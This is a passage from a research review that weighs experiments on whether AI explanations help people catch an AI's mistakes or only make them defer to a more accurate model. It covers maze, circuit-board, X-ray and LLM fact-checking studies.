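Of the participants who had seen explanations, 42% said that they had used them, but only 17 people, or 5%, described using them to check the AI's reasoning. One of the 17 wrote that Marvin sometimes focused on the wrong points, which made them cautious about its advice. Explanations are supposed to help people judge advice in this way. More people (29) had used the highlights to skim the review faster. Saving time could be useful in itself, but this experiment measured only accuracy.

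Checking was rarest on the LSAT, where only 2% of those who used the explanations did it. The researchers suggest that checking was too much work. A person more or less has to solve a logic question to test a written argument about it.

### Could something else explain the result?

The choice of reviews probably made complementary performance easier to achieve. The researchers removed ambiguous reviews because nobody can score an answer when the truth is unclear, so the AI's remaining mistakes were on reviews that people tend to find clear. By the figures above, unaided people correctly judged about 87% of the beer reviews that the AI got wrong, compared with 82% of beer reviews overall. In the income task, by contrast, people had done worse on the cases where the AI was unsure. Teams may find it harder to outperform both the person and the AI alone on items that haven't been filtered this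 way.

Selection is a less serious problem for the comparison between groups, since every group judged the same items. It may even strengthen the negative result, because if explanations can expose an AI's mistakes, they should do so most easily on reviews that people can judge correctly on their own.

The feedback could have made the explanations less useful. Workers who learn the right answer within seconds, 50 times in a row, can find out for themselves how far to trust an AI and its confidence scores. A doctor, who may wait weeks to learn whether a prediction came true, might need an explanation more. Bansal and colleagues do not discuss this, but they warn that results from crowd workers on everyday tasks may not carry over to experts making high-stakes decisions. They also tested only two formats, highlighted words and short written arguments.

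Another worry is that people saw the AI's answer before forming their own. Bansal and colleagues admit that with the recommendation and highlights already on the page, it was "almost impossible for the human to reason independently". In the LSAT task they put the AI's material in a separate panel, and more people there reported deciding first and checking afterwards. They suggest that future systems could wait for the person's answer, or show an explanation only when the person and the AI disagree. They note that Green and Chen had good results when people made a forecast before seeing the model's. But people who have to solve every item before getting help don't save any time.

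Berger and colleagues' results give some idea of how much answering independently might help. Their scheme, in which a person and the AI answer separately and a second person settles disagreements, beat the confidence-only group by 2.2 points on the book reviews but by only 0.3 on the beer reviews, a difference that could be chance. The scheme also brings in a second person for 22% of the book reviews and 30% of the beer reviews, so it doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Still, the results give no reason to think that the order of events hid a large benefit on the beer reviews.

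The most serious problem is the comparison group. The heatmap in the hotel-review experiment only had to improve on the AI's label, whereas the explanations here had to improve on a label and a confidence score. The baseline therefore became harder to beat at the same time as the AI's accuracy advantage disappeared. Perhaps explanations do help people sense when an AI is unsure, and they added nothing here because the confidence score already gave people that information.

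Bansal and colleagues' practical defence of the tougher baseline is a good answer for someone designing a system, but it doesn't settle why the gains from the earlier studies vanished.

Some evidence from other experiments suggests that the score was not the whole reason. The coloured bars in the income experiment did not help people notice when the AI was unsure, even without a score on the screen. In the reoffending experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, where the accuracy gap was only five points, adding explanations to the predictions made no significant difference. However, both experiments were smaller and used other kinds of explanation, and could have missed a modest gain. A cleaner test would keep the task, the explanations and the comparison group the same, and change only the AI's accuracy.

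## Experiments that vary how good the AI is

Explanations added 10.6 points to accuracy in the hotel-review experiment, where the AI was 36 points more accurate than its users. They added six points in the meal experiment, where the gap was 29 points, and nothing measurable in the income and beer-review experiments, where it was ten points or less. The deference account predicts this pattern, but the experiments also differ in nearly everything else. Hardly anyone can spot a fake hotel review, for example, while most people can tell whether a beer review is positive. The beer-review experiment also had a tougher comparison group, and the meal photographs let participants check the AI's reasoning. Any of these differences could explain the smaller gains.

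A direct test would vary the accuracy gap between people and the AI within one experiment and measure what the explanation adds at each level. If an explanation only makes people defer more, its effect on their accuracy should shrink as the gap narrows and vanish when they and the AI are equally accurate. An explanation that helps people recognise the AI's mistakes should still help at that point.

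### Giving the AI unfamiliar cases

Researchers can make an AI less accurate by giving it cases unlike those it learned from. They usually split a dataset at random into training and test cases, so the two resemble each other. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, argued that this makes the AI look better and leaves people little to contribute. They tested people and simple linear models on both familiar (in-distribution) and unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) cases.

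In two of their tasks, participants predicted whether a criminal defendant would be rearrested or miss court before trial, or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The models were trained only on defendants aged about 25 or over, and the unfamiliar cases involved younger defendants. Such a model may make a wrong prediction about a 20-year-old with one prior arrest, because its training data came from people who had had more years in which to be arrested. In the third task, participants read a short online biography and picked the person's profession from five options. The unfamiliar biographies were shorter than any in the training data.

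Each task had 1,296 Mechanical Turk workers in six conditions, and each worker judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases.

| Cases | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI's label and an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial, familiar | 60.9% | 68.4% | Significantly below the AI |
| Pretrial, unfamiliar | 55.9% | 55.0% | About level with the AI |
| Reoffending, familiar | 60.0% | 65.5% | Significantly below the AI |
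| Reoffending, unfamiliar | 54.5% | 56.1% | About level with the AI |
| Professions, familiar | 63.5% | 84.1% | Significantly below the AI |
| Professions, unfamiliar | 68.4% | 76.6% | Significantly below the AI |

Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed this experiment. Their figures seem to come from the familiar pretrial cases, the only ones where the AI's accuracy matches. By those figures, people with static explanations accepted about 85% of the AI's right predictions and 87% of its wrong ones, so they gained almost nothing over working alone.

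Seeing the AI's label and an explanation raised accuracy only for the biographies, where the AI had the biggest lead over people. The improvement was clear for the familiar biographies (p < 0.001) and weaker for the short ones, where the AI's lead was smaller and one of the three assisted groups did not significantly beat people alone. For the defendants, none of the six conditions differed significantly in accuracy. This pattern is consistent with deference, which helps more when the AI's lead is larger. But every group that saw the label also saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show what the explanation added. Liu and colleagues referred readers to earlier studies on that question.

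They compared static and interactive explanations. Static explanations coloured the important words or attributes. Interactive ones also let people change a defendant's age or delete a word from a biography and see whether the prediction changed. Interactive explanations did not make people significantly more accurate or better at rejecting wrong predictions, although people judging defendants more often called them useful. They may even have encouraged prejudice. In the reoffending task, people who used them were more likely to name race and sex among the attributes that influenced them most.

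On the unfamiliar defendants, people and the AI were nearly equally accurate, but the teams did not significantly beat the AI. Liu and colleagues concluded that similar accuracy may not be enough for complementary performance. That seems right, though these cases are a harsh test. The two outcomes were equally common, so guessing would score 50%, and neither people nor the AI did much better. In the beer-review experiment, both scored above 80%.

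Changing the cases also changed how hard the task was for people. The younger defendants were harder for unaided participants, and the shorter biographies were easier. People agreed with the AI about ten points less often on the unfamiliar defendants. Liu and colleagues suggest that people seemed to recognise that the AI was less reliable there. But agreement also fell among people who never saw the AI's predictions, so at least some of the drop must have come from the cases themselves.

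### Two tasks in one experiment

Alufaisan and colleagues used the same procedure and kind of explanation for predicting incomes and reoffending, which allows a fairer comparison between a wide accuracy gap and a narrow one. The AI's lead over people was between five and six percentage points on reoffending and about 20 on incomes. For incomes, the paper's averages and test statistics imply that people scored roughly 64% alone, 70% with the AI's prediction, and 74% with the prediction and an explanation.

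Seeing the AI's prediction therefore added about six points when the gap was wide and had no detectable effect when it was narrow. Adding an explanation raised scores on the income task by another three or four points, but that could easily be chance. Across both tasks, people who saw explanations did not follow the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its predictions (p = 0.62). Deferring to a much more accurate AI improves people's accuracy, but they may not defer more just because they see an explanation. If the extra points on the income task are real, they may have come from better choices about when to follow the AI.

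The experiment was too small to show whether explanations help more when the accuracy gap between the AI and its users is wide. The difference between the explanation's effects on the two tasks has a margin of error of about five points. Deference would have produced a difference of only about four points, even if explanations had raised switching by 30 points on both tasks.

The data might support a finer test. Each participant judged a random set of 50 cases, so the AI was more accurate for some people than for others. Each additional point of AI accuracy was associated with about 0.7 points of participant accuracy. If explanations increase deference, this relationship should be steeper for people who see them. The published regression tests whether the relationship differs between the two tasks, but apparently not whether it differs between the groups with and without explanations. That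 comparison would also have to account for case difficulty, because easy cases raise both the AI's and the person's scores.

Several of the same researchers have since come closer to a direct test. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either incomes or whether students would pass a course. The AI, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, was right about 72–76% of the time on incomes and 67–69% on students. For each task, one group saw only the AI's predictions, and three groups also saw written explanations that varied in how persuasive they were.

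The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.44), and their effect did not differ significantly between the tasks (p = 0.75). But they changed how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03), and the increase was clearest for neutrally worded explanations. In an exploratory analysis, agreement with wrong predictions rose at least as much as agreement with right ones.

Deference should produce more agreement without more accuracy when the AI is about as good as its users. However, the experiment had no group working alone, so nobody knows how large the gap was between the AI's accuracy and the users' own. The AI's accuracy also differed by only about six points between the tasks. If people were equally good at both, an explanation that raised switching by 30 points would have improved their accuracy by less than two points more on the task where the AI was more accurate. With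 40 people in each group, the experiment had little chance of detecting such a small difference.

Separate results for right and wrong recommendations offer a shortcut. Suppose an explanation raises people's accuracy by x when the AI is right and lowers it by y when the AI is wrong. Its overall effect is then

a·x − (1 − a)·y,

so an experiment with one AI could predict what the same explanation would do with a better or worse one, as long as x and y stayed the same. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports the necessary figures. When the AI was right, people's accuracy went from 64.8% before the explanation to 62.0% after it. When the AI was wrong, it stayed at 33.7%. There is no sign of increased deference here, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule it out. The shortcut may also fail if people respond to explanations differently once they have seen how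 often the AI is wrong.

### Varying the user's skill

The accuracy gap also depends on the user. For *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) recruited 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and judging whether the blood in a vessel is flowing or has stalled. The researchers simulated an AI that was right 75% of the time and grouped the players by how well they had done without it.

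| Players | Number | Alone | With the AI | AI's lead over the players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low performers | 16 | 51% | 67% | 24 points |
| Mid performers | 33 | 68% | 74% | 7 points |
| High performers | 9 | 88% | 88% | −13 points |

The gains shrink as the gap between the AI's accuracy and the players' narrows, as the deference formula predicts. Low performers gained as much as they would have by blindly siding with the AI in two-thirds of disagreements. At that same rate, the formula predicts that high performers would lose almost nine points, but they lost none. They must have followed the AI less often or been better at spotting its mistakes.

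Sorting people by a test score exaggerates such differences, because some of the low performers were unlucky on that test and would have improved anyway. This was probably a small problem here, since the low performers had scored 53% on an earlier round of 20 videos and the high performers 83%.

Inkpen and colleagues also varied the kind of mistake the AI made, comparing three versions that were each 75% accurate. One rarely missed a stalled vessel but often raised false alarms. Mid performers improved from 70% to 80% with this version, but gained only about four points with each of the other two. Players were already good at recognising flowing vessels, so they could reject many of the false alarms. Only eight mid performers used this version, but the result fits the earlier evidence that partners do best when they make different mistakes.

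None of these players saw an explanation. The Quiz Bowl experiment showed explanations to both novices and enthusiasts, but only the enthusiasts competed against one another, so the groups differed in more than skill.

### Keeping accuracy fixed and changing the confidence scores

How much an AI can help also depends on more than its accuracy. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, varied the AI's "metacognitive sensitivity", meaning how well its confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones. They measured this by AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

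In one experiment, 110 participants watched three-second animations of coloured dots and said which of four colours was the most common. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence score, and could change their own answer. Each person did this 100 times with one of five AIs and found out the right answer each time.

Li and Steyvers also worked out how well an ideal user could do. Such a user keeps their own answer when the AI's confidence is below a certain point and takes the AI's answer when it is above. The best switching point is where the AI is exactly as likely to be right as the user. For a user who is equally sure of every answer, this gives

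team accuracy = h·[a·Φ(r) + (1 − a)·Φ(r + d)] + a·[1 − Φ(r)],

r = [logit(h) − logit(a)]/d − d/2.

In this formula, d is the distance between the AI's average confidence on right and wrong answers, in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and logit(x) is the log-odds ln(x/(1 − x)). Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers that fall below the switching point, and Φ(r + d) is the share of its wrong answers that fall below it. The first part of the formula covers the cases where users keep their own answer, and the second covers the cases where they take the AI's.

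The last column below applies the formula to each group's own starting accuracy.

| AI accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People before advice | People after advice | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

With the AI's accuracy fixed at 66%, better confidence scores raised people's final accuracy from 67% to 78%. Always copying the AI would have given about 66% in all four groups. Better confidence scores also made people significantly more likely to beat both the AI and their own first answers (p = 0.003). The human-AI team's average lead over its more accurate member was about ten points larger with the best scores than with the worst.

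The 55% AI with excellent confidence scores helped people significantly more than the three 66% AIs with poorer ones. People made good use of the scores, coming within about four points of the ideal user in every group. (They could slightly exceed the ideal because real people are surer of some answers than others.)

Li and Steyvers did not test explanations, but their scores showed people when to distrust the AI, as explanations are supposed to do. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, found something similar with an income model that was 80% accurate. Some participants saw the model's confidence, and others saw how accurate it was for similar people. Both helped people judge when to trust the model, even though the researchers chose the cases so that half of its mistakes came with misleadingly high figures.

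### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments tests the same explanation at both a wide and a narrow accuracy gap while keeping everything else the same, and possibly nobody has published one that does. A simple version would have five groups. One would judge a set of items alone, and the other four would judge the same items with either a strong AI or one about as accurate as people, with or without an explanation. If the explanation helped only with the strong AI, and people became equally quick to accept right and wrong advice, that would be good evidence for deference.

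It is hard to make the AI worse without changing anything else. Choosing harder items also changes the task for people. Training a weaker model on less data keeps the items the same and produces real mistakes with real explanations, but the explanations may also get worse. Researchers can fully control a simulated AI's accuracy, but they then have to invent explanations for its mistakes, and can easily make them too obvious or too persuasive. Given Li and Steyvers' results, the two AIs' confidence scores should also be equally informative, or hidden.

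The number of people the test would need depends on how much the explanation raises switching. Suppose each person judges 20 items and individual scores vary by about ten points. If the explanation raised switching by 30 points and the gaps were 36 points and zero, about 27 people in each of the four AI groups would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it raised switching by only ten points, each group would need about 240 people.

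## Tasks in which the explanation lets the user check the answer

An explanation that leads people to accept fewer of an AI's mistakes, without also leading them to reject correct answers, must do more than encourage deference. Few of the explanations described so far had this effect. The photographs of similar meals probably did, because anyone could check them.

Fok and Weld built a theory around this kind of case, arguing that an explanation helps a decision-maker only to the extent that it makes the recommendation easier to verify. Most researchers in the field have instead aimed for an accurate account of how the AI reached its answer. On Fok and Weld's theory, the account's accuracy hardly matters for a single decision. A complete list of a large model's numerical weights is useless despite being accurate, and a justification that the AI made up afterwards is useful if the reader can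 check it.

### Tracing a route and rereading a review

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. If an AI outputs only that there is a way through, the user must either solve the maze or trust the answer. If the AI also draws its route, the user can follow the line and check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a route. They compare this to NP-complete problems, whose solutions are quick to check but, as far as anyone knows, slow to find.

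Whether highlighting lets the user check an answer depends on the task. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia settles where Einstein was born. A mixed review does contain the highlighted praise, but the reader still has to weigh it against the complaints, which was the original task.

An explanation can also let the user check only part of an answer. Fok and Weld expect that a route with its last tenth missing would still save enough work to be useful. A route that crosses a wall shows that the AI's reasoning is wrong, but not that the maze has no exit. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one of them does little to show which is nearest. Fok and Weld predict people would need to see the shortest route to each.

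Some explanations can reveal an obvious error, such as a cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung, even though they can't confirm that an answer is correct. Fok and Weld doubt that this helps often. AIs usually make mistakes for plausible reasons. They also sometimes reach the correct answer for bad reasons, so a user who rejects an answer because of a bad explanation may be rejecting a correct one.

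As evidence, they list 29 results from earlier studies. They class the explanations as verifiable in five of these, and say all five showed complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. In 21 of the other 24, the team did not outperform both partners. In the remaining three it did, but people also managed this without an explanation, when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence score.

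The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the studies after the results were public, and some of the entries are doubtful. They count the Quiz Bowl experiment among the five successes, although nobody measured how the AI would have done alone. They also count the meal experiment as a failure with unverifiable explanations, even though its photographs let people catch mistakes. Testing the theory requires experiments that change only how easy an explanation is to check.

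### Grading reliance by outcome or by strategy

Fok and Weld also think researchers use "appropriate reliance" to mean two different things. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepts the AI's answer when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepts the AI's answer whenever the AI is more likely than they are to be right, whether or not that answer turns out to be right.

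They prefer the second. Suppose two loan applications are identical and the AI predicts that both borrowers will repay, but one defaults. Graded by outcome, a lender who trusted the AI both times relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once, even though the lender had no way to tell the cases apart. Or suppose a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%. Deferring to the AI is sensible, even in the rare case where it is wrong.

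Good outcome-graded reliance doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is only 10% accurate but gives explanations they can check perfectly. Both accept its right answers and solve the rest themselves. If their errors are independent of the AI's,

team accuracy = a + (1 − a)·h.

Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, reaches 82%, and Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches 55%. Their results are very different even though their reliance is equally good. With perfect checking, the formula gives the same accuracy as always siding with whoever is right, which is the highest accuracy that choosing between the two answers can achieve.

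Overreliance and the switch rates measure decisions by their outcomes. This is a poor way to judge one person's decision but a good way to compare randomly assigned groups on the same items, because luck affects both groups alike. When people can check an answer, the definitions based on strategy and on outcome also nearly coincide, because someone who has traced a route knows whether the AI is right.

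### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran the experiments behind the maze example in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In their model, a person can solve the task, check the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked. Solving and checking take effort, while accepting takes almost none but risks a mistake, and people choose whichever seems most worthwhile. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. The model predicts that explanations will help most when tasks are hard and the explanations are easy to read, and that people will accept fewer wrong answers when right answers pay more.

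Online participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. Easy mazes were 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25, and hard ones 50 by 50. A simulated AI was right on exactly 80% of them, and people working alone in pilot studies averaged 83.5% across all difficulties. The main explanation was a drawn route, which ran through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. Participants got feedback during practice but not during the test, and nobody told them how accurate the AI was.

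The first study had 340 participants, half of whom saw the route drawn and half of whom saw only the AI's answer. The second added 170 people who saw the route as written directions ("left, up, right") and compared them with the 170 who had seen it drawn. In the fourth, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer. The table gives the estimated reduction in overreliance, with 95% intervals.

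| Comparison | Mazes | Reduction in overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn route, compared with no explanation | Easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Drawn route, compared with no explanation | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Drawn route, compared with no explanation | Hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| The same, in the bonus study | Hard | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) |
| Drawn route, compared with written directions | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
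| Drawn route, compared with written directions | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| 50-cent bonus, compared with 1 cent | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

These numbers appear to be differences in log-odds. If so, the drawn route cut the odds of accepting a wrong exit on hard mazes by a factor of nearly six in the first study. If people would accept half of the wrong exits without the route, they would accept about 15% with it.

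On the hard mazes, people who saw the drawn route overrelied on the AI less and were more accurate than people who saw only its answer. Deference would have increased overreliance. General scepticism can't explain the result either, because the AI was right four times out of five, so people who rejected more of its answers at random would have become less accurate. The accuracy gain was an exploratory finding, but the drop in overreliance was a preregistered prediction and held up in a second sample.

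The written directions are the best evidence for the verification theory. They contain the same information as the drawn route, but are tedious to follow through a maze. They did not detectably change overreliance compared with giving no explanation. Having the information was not enough to reduce overreliance, because people also had to be able to check it easily. If any explanation makes an AI look competent, the directions should have increased overreliance, but they did not.

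The evidence that explanations help more on harder tasks is weaker. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that the drawn route made no difference on easy mazes, but the interval for easy mazes is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one on hard mazes. They predicted a reduction on medium mazes but did not find a clear one. A simpler reason to expect little benefit on easy mazes is that people accepted far fewer wrong exits there to begin with.

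In a small exploratory study, 15 people saw routes that turned blue after crossing a wall. None accepted a wrong exit, but each person saw only three, for a total of 45 decisions. The blue line also flagged the error more than it explained the AI's answer, and a designer could add it only if they already knew where the AI had gone wrong.

The last study measured how much 76 people valued explanations. Participants repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer and earning less for solving one with an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn route on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for written directions. Unlike the participants in the meal experiment, they valued the better explanation more, perhaps because the difference in effort was obvious.

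Vasconcelos and colleagues also disclose that they cut short two earlier preregistered studies because the effects did not look large. Participants answered questions about Wikipedia passages with the AI's answer highlighted in the text, much like the Einstein example. The researchers suspect that even the hard version, with five paragraphs, was easy to skim for the answer, and many participants described doing so. This explanation fits the cost-benefit model, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results.

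### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

Mazes are artificial, and the simulated AI always drew a route that exposed its error. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested real models with people who do the task for a living. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one.

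Everyone saw an AI score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 indicated a possible problem. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the areas that had lowered the score. The comparison group still had more than a yes-or-no label, because the score also showed how strongly the AI indicated a problem. All the factory workers had a picture of a faultless board to compare against.

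The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on normal images and accuracy on images with a defect or lesion. The last row of the table is the second row minus the third.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
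| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |
| Difference | 79.9 | 95.5 | 30.1 | 32.9 |

The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6% on the circuit boards and 82.2% on the X-rays. In the published version, Senoner and colleagues estimated the heatmap's effect at 7.7 points for the workers (95% interval 3.3 to 12.0) and 4.7 for the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3).

Factory workers with heatmaps followed more of the AI's right predictions and fewer of its wrong ones than workers without them, and both differences were statistically significant. The heatmaps raised ordinary accuracy by about 5.2 points, of which 5.0 came from following right predictions and less than 0.3 from overruling wrong ones. Judging by its published scores, the AI was wrong on only five of the 200 boards, with three false alarms and two missed defects. Workers without heatmaps overruled it on 4.3 of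 those five, on average, and workers with heatmaps on 4.8.

Workers with the heatmap agreed with the model more often, but they didn't defer to it indiscriminately. The heatmap showed them where to look, so they could compare one spot with the faultless board instead of searching the whole board. Workers with only the score had to find the defect themselves, and may have approved the board when they couldn't. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with Mechanical Turk workers, the heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points. Expertise therefore seems to have mattered little, which makes sense if a person only has to compare two pictures.

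The radiologists' improvement looks much more like deference. With heatmaps they followed 9.7 percentage points more of the right predictions and 6.9 points more of the wrong ones, so their ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones barely changed. The increase for wrong predictions may be due to chance, because the AI's scores imply that it made only five mistakes here too. Still, Senoner and colleagues had expected heatmaps to help experts overrule wrong predictions, and the radiology results show no sign of this.

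Both groups of radiologists found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so all the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Radiologists without heatmaps raised false alarms on about 32% of the normal X-rays, and those with heatmaps on about 23%. The AI did so on only 7%, so agreeing with it more often was bound to help. The verification theory could explain the difference between the experiments. A heatmap can direct a radiologist to a shadow on the lung, but deciding whether the shadow is a lesion takes the same expert judgement as before, and the radiologist has no faultless picture to compare it with. The experiments weren't designed to test this, and they differ in many other ways.

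### How much the theory can promise

Neither experiment had a group working without the AI, so neither can establish complementary performance. Among the factory workers who saw heatmaps, 73.1% beat the AI, and their average was 0.7 points above its score. They probably also did better than they would have alone. Whether the radiologists beat the AI depends on the measure. With heatmaps, they were 1.6 points ahead of the AI in balanced accuracy and found far more of the lesions than the AI, which caught 71.4%. But they were right on only about 79% of X-rays, compared with 90% for the AI alone.

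The maze experiments have a similar gap. Vasconcelos and colleagues compared people who saw explanations with people who saw only the AI's answer, and had no group that did the whole test alone. People who reject a wrong exit still have to find the right one, so catching an error helps most when they could have solved the maze without help. Suppose the AI is wrong on a fifth of the mazes, and an explanation cuts overreliance on those mazes from 50% to zero. If people then guess among the other three exits, their overall accuracy rises by only 3.3 percentage points. If they solve those mazes with their usual 83.5% accuracy, it rises by more than eight points.

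Checkable tasks may also be rare, as Fok and Weld themselves think, and most of the tasks in the early studies support this view. Nobody can check today whether a borrower will default or a defendant will reoffend, because the answer depends partly on things that haven't happened yet. Even on the circuit boards, a worker can confirm a defect that the heatmap marks, but a blank heatmap doesn't prove that the board is sound. The workers with heatmaps found 93.0% of the defects, and the AI alone found 92.9%.

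People may not need much help with tasks where checking is easy. Solving some of these tasks takes hardly longer than checking the answer, as with the easy mazes and probably the Wikipedia passages. A computer could check the answers to others. A few lines of code can test whether a route crosses a wall, so a real maze-solving program would never offer a route that does. Explanations that let the user check the answer are most useful when a task is slow to solve and the check is easy for a person but hard for a machine, such as seeing that a suspected defect is only a speck of dust.

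More recent work gives the theory some indirect support. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large preregistered experiment with language models, in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Citing sources, which readers can use to check an answer, was associated with less overreliance.

*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* reports that explanations reduced errors among people reading radiology reports, even when the AI was wrong, and attributes this to readers monitoring their own thinking. If that is right, an explanation can sometimes prompt people to check their own answers, which helps even those who have no way to check the AI's.

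## Explanations written by language models

Most of the explanations in the earlier experiments were coloured words, bars or pictures. A large language model (LLM) such as ChatGPT explains its answers in prose, usually without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, point out that such an explanation is a case for the answer and need not describe how the model reached it. An LLM can therefore write a fluent case for a wrong answer, as Bansal and colleagues did by hand for their LSAT questions. LLMs are also more accurate than their users on many subjects, so new studies could easily repeat the problem with the early ones, where explanations appeared to help because users deferred to a more accurate model.

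### Fact-checking with ChatGPT

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 online participants to judge whether claims were true. Other people had based the claims on Wikipedia articles and written them to fool readers. The researchers gave ChatGPT ten Wikipedia passages per claim and asked for a verdict and a short explanation. They divided the participants into five groups of 16, and each person judged 20 claims.

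People alone were right 59% of the time and ChatGPT 78%. People who saw its verdict and explanation scored 74%, which is augmentation but not complementary performance. No group saw the verdict without the explanation, so nobody can say how much of the 15-point gain came from the explanation. The study does give separate results for ChatGPT's right and wrong verdicts:

| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
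|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict, explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides, no verdict | 73% | 56% |

Comparing the first two rows gives rough switch rates. When participants and ChatGPT disagreed, participants chose ChatGPT's answer about 67% of the time when it was right and 29% when it was wrong. By the deference formula, about 11 points of the improvement came from deferring to a more accurate model and about six from choosing well when to defer.

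These estimates are uncertain because only about 70 answers in each group involved a wrong verdict. Si and colleagues call the drop from 49% to 35% significant, but their p-values appear to be one-sided. The published averages and spreads give a two-sided p-value of about 0.1.

Some of the participants' correct decisions came from reading the explanation. When participants rightly rejected a wrong verdict, the most common reason (41%) was that ChatGPT had contradicted itself. In one case, it called a claim about a man's death and burial false, then gave details that confirmed it.

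People who saw arguments for both sides judged claims much more accurately when ChatGPT had got them wrong, but much less accurately when it had got them right. Bansal and colleagues had seen the same trade-off. ChatGPT's arguments for the two sides sometimes reached the same conclusion, so they were less balanced than intended.

Participants were about as accurate overall with the Wikipedia passages as with the explanations (73%), but they needed 2.5 minutes per claim instead of one. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which people checked AI-generated answers against a document. They worked faster with retrieved passages than with the full document, and the quality of their work was comparable. An LLM's explanation of whether the document supported the answer also sped them up, but they relied on it too much and became less accurate.

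### Explanations and sources

Kim and colleagues did include responses that gave only the answer. Their 308 participants each answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from a fictional LLM called Theta, whose responses came from real systems. Theta answered exactly half of the questions correctly. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right, so people alone would probably have scored somewhat below Theta. Participants received no feedback and did not know how accurate Theta was.

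The last column is the average of accuracy on right and wrong answers:

| Theta's response | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Averaged over the responses with and without links, an explanation raised agreement with right answers by about nine points and with wrong answers by about seven. Accuracy rose by only about one point, because Theta was wrong as often as it was right. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same shifts in agreement would raise accuracy by about seven points. An experiment with that AI would have the same confound as the earlier heatmap studies, because explanations would seem to improve decisions even though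 people were accepting more of the AI's mistakes.

Explanations also made participants more confident, whether Theta was right or wrong. Without links, they rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost equally, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7.

Links to sources did better. Without an explanation, they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, and the difference between these effects was significant (p = 0.002). This fits the theory that people benefit from information they can check. But adding an explanation to the links raised agreement with wrong answers almost to its level when participants saw only the answer. Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. Those who did were more accurate on the questions where they clicked, though they may have been more careful to begin with. The links were real and mostly reliable, which users can't always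 count on.

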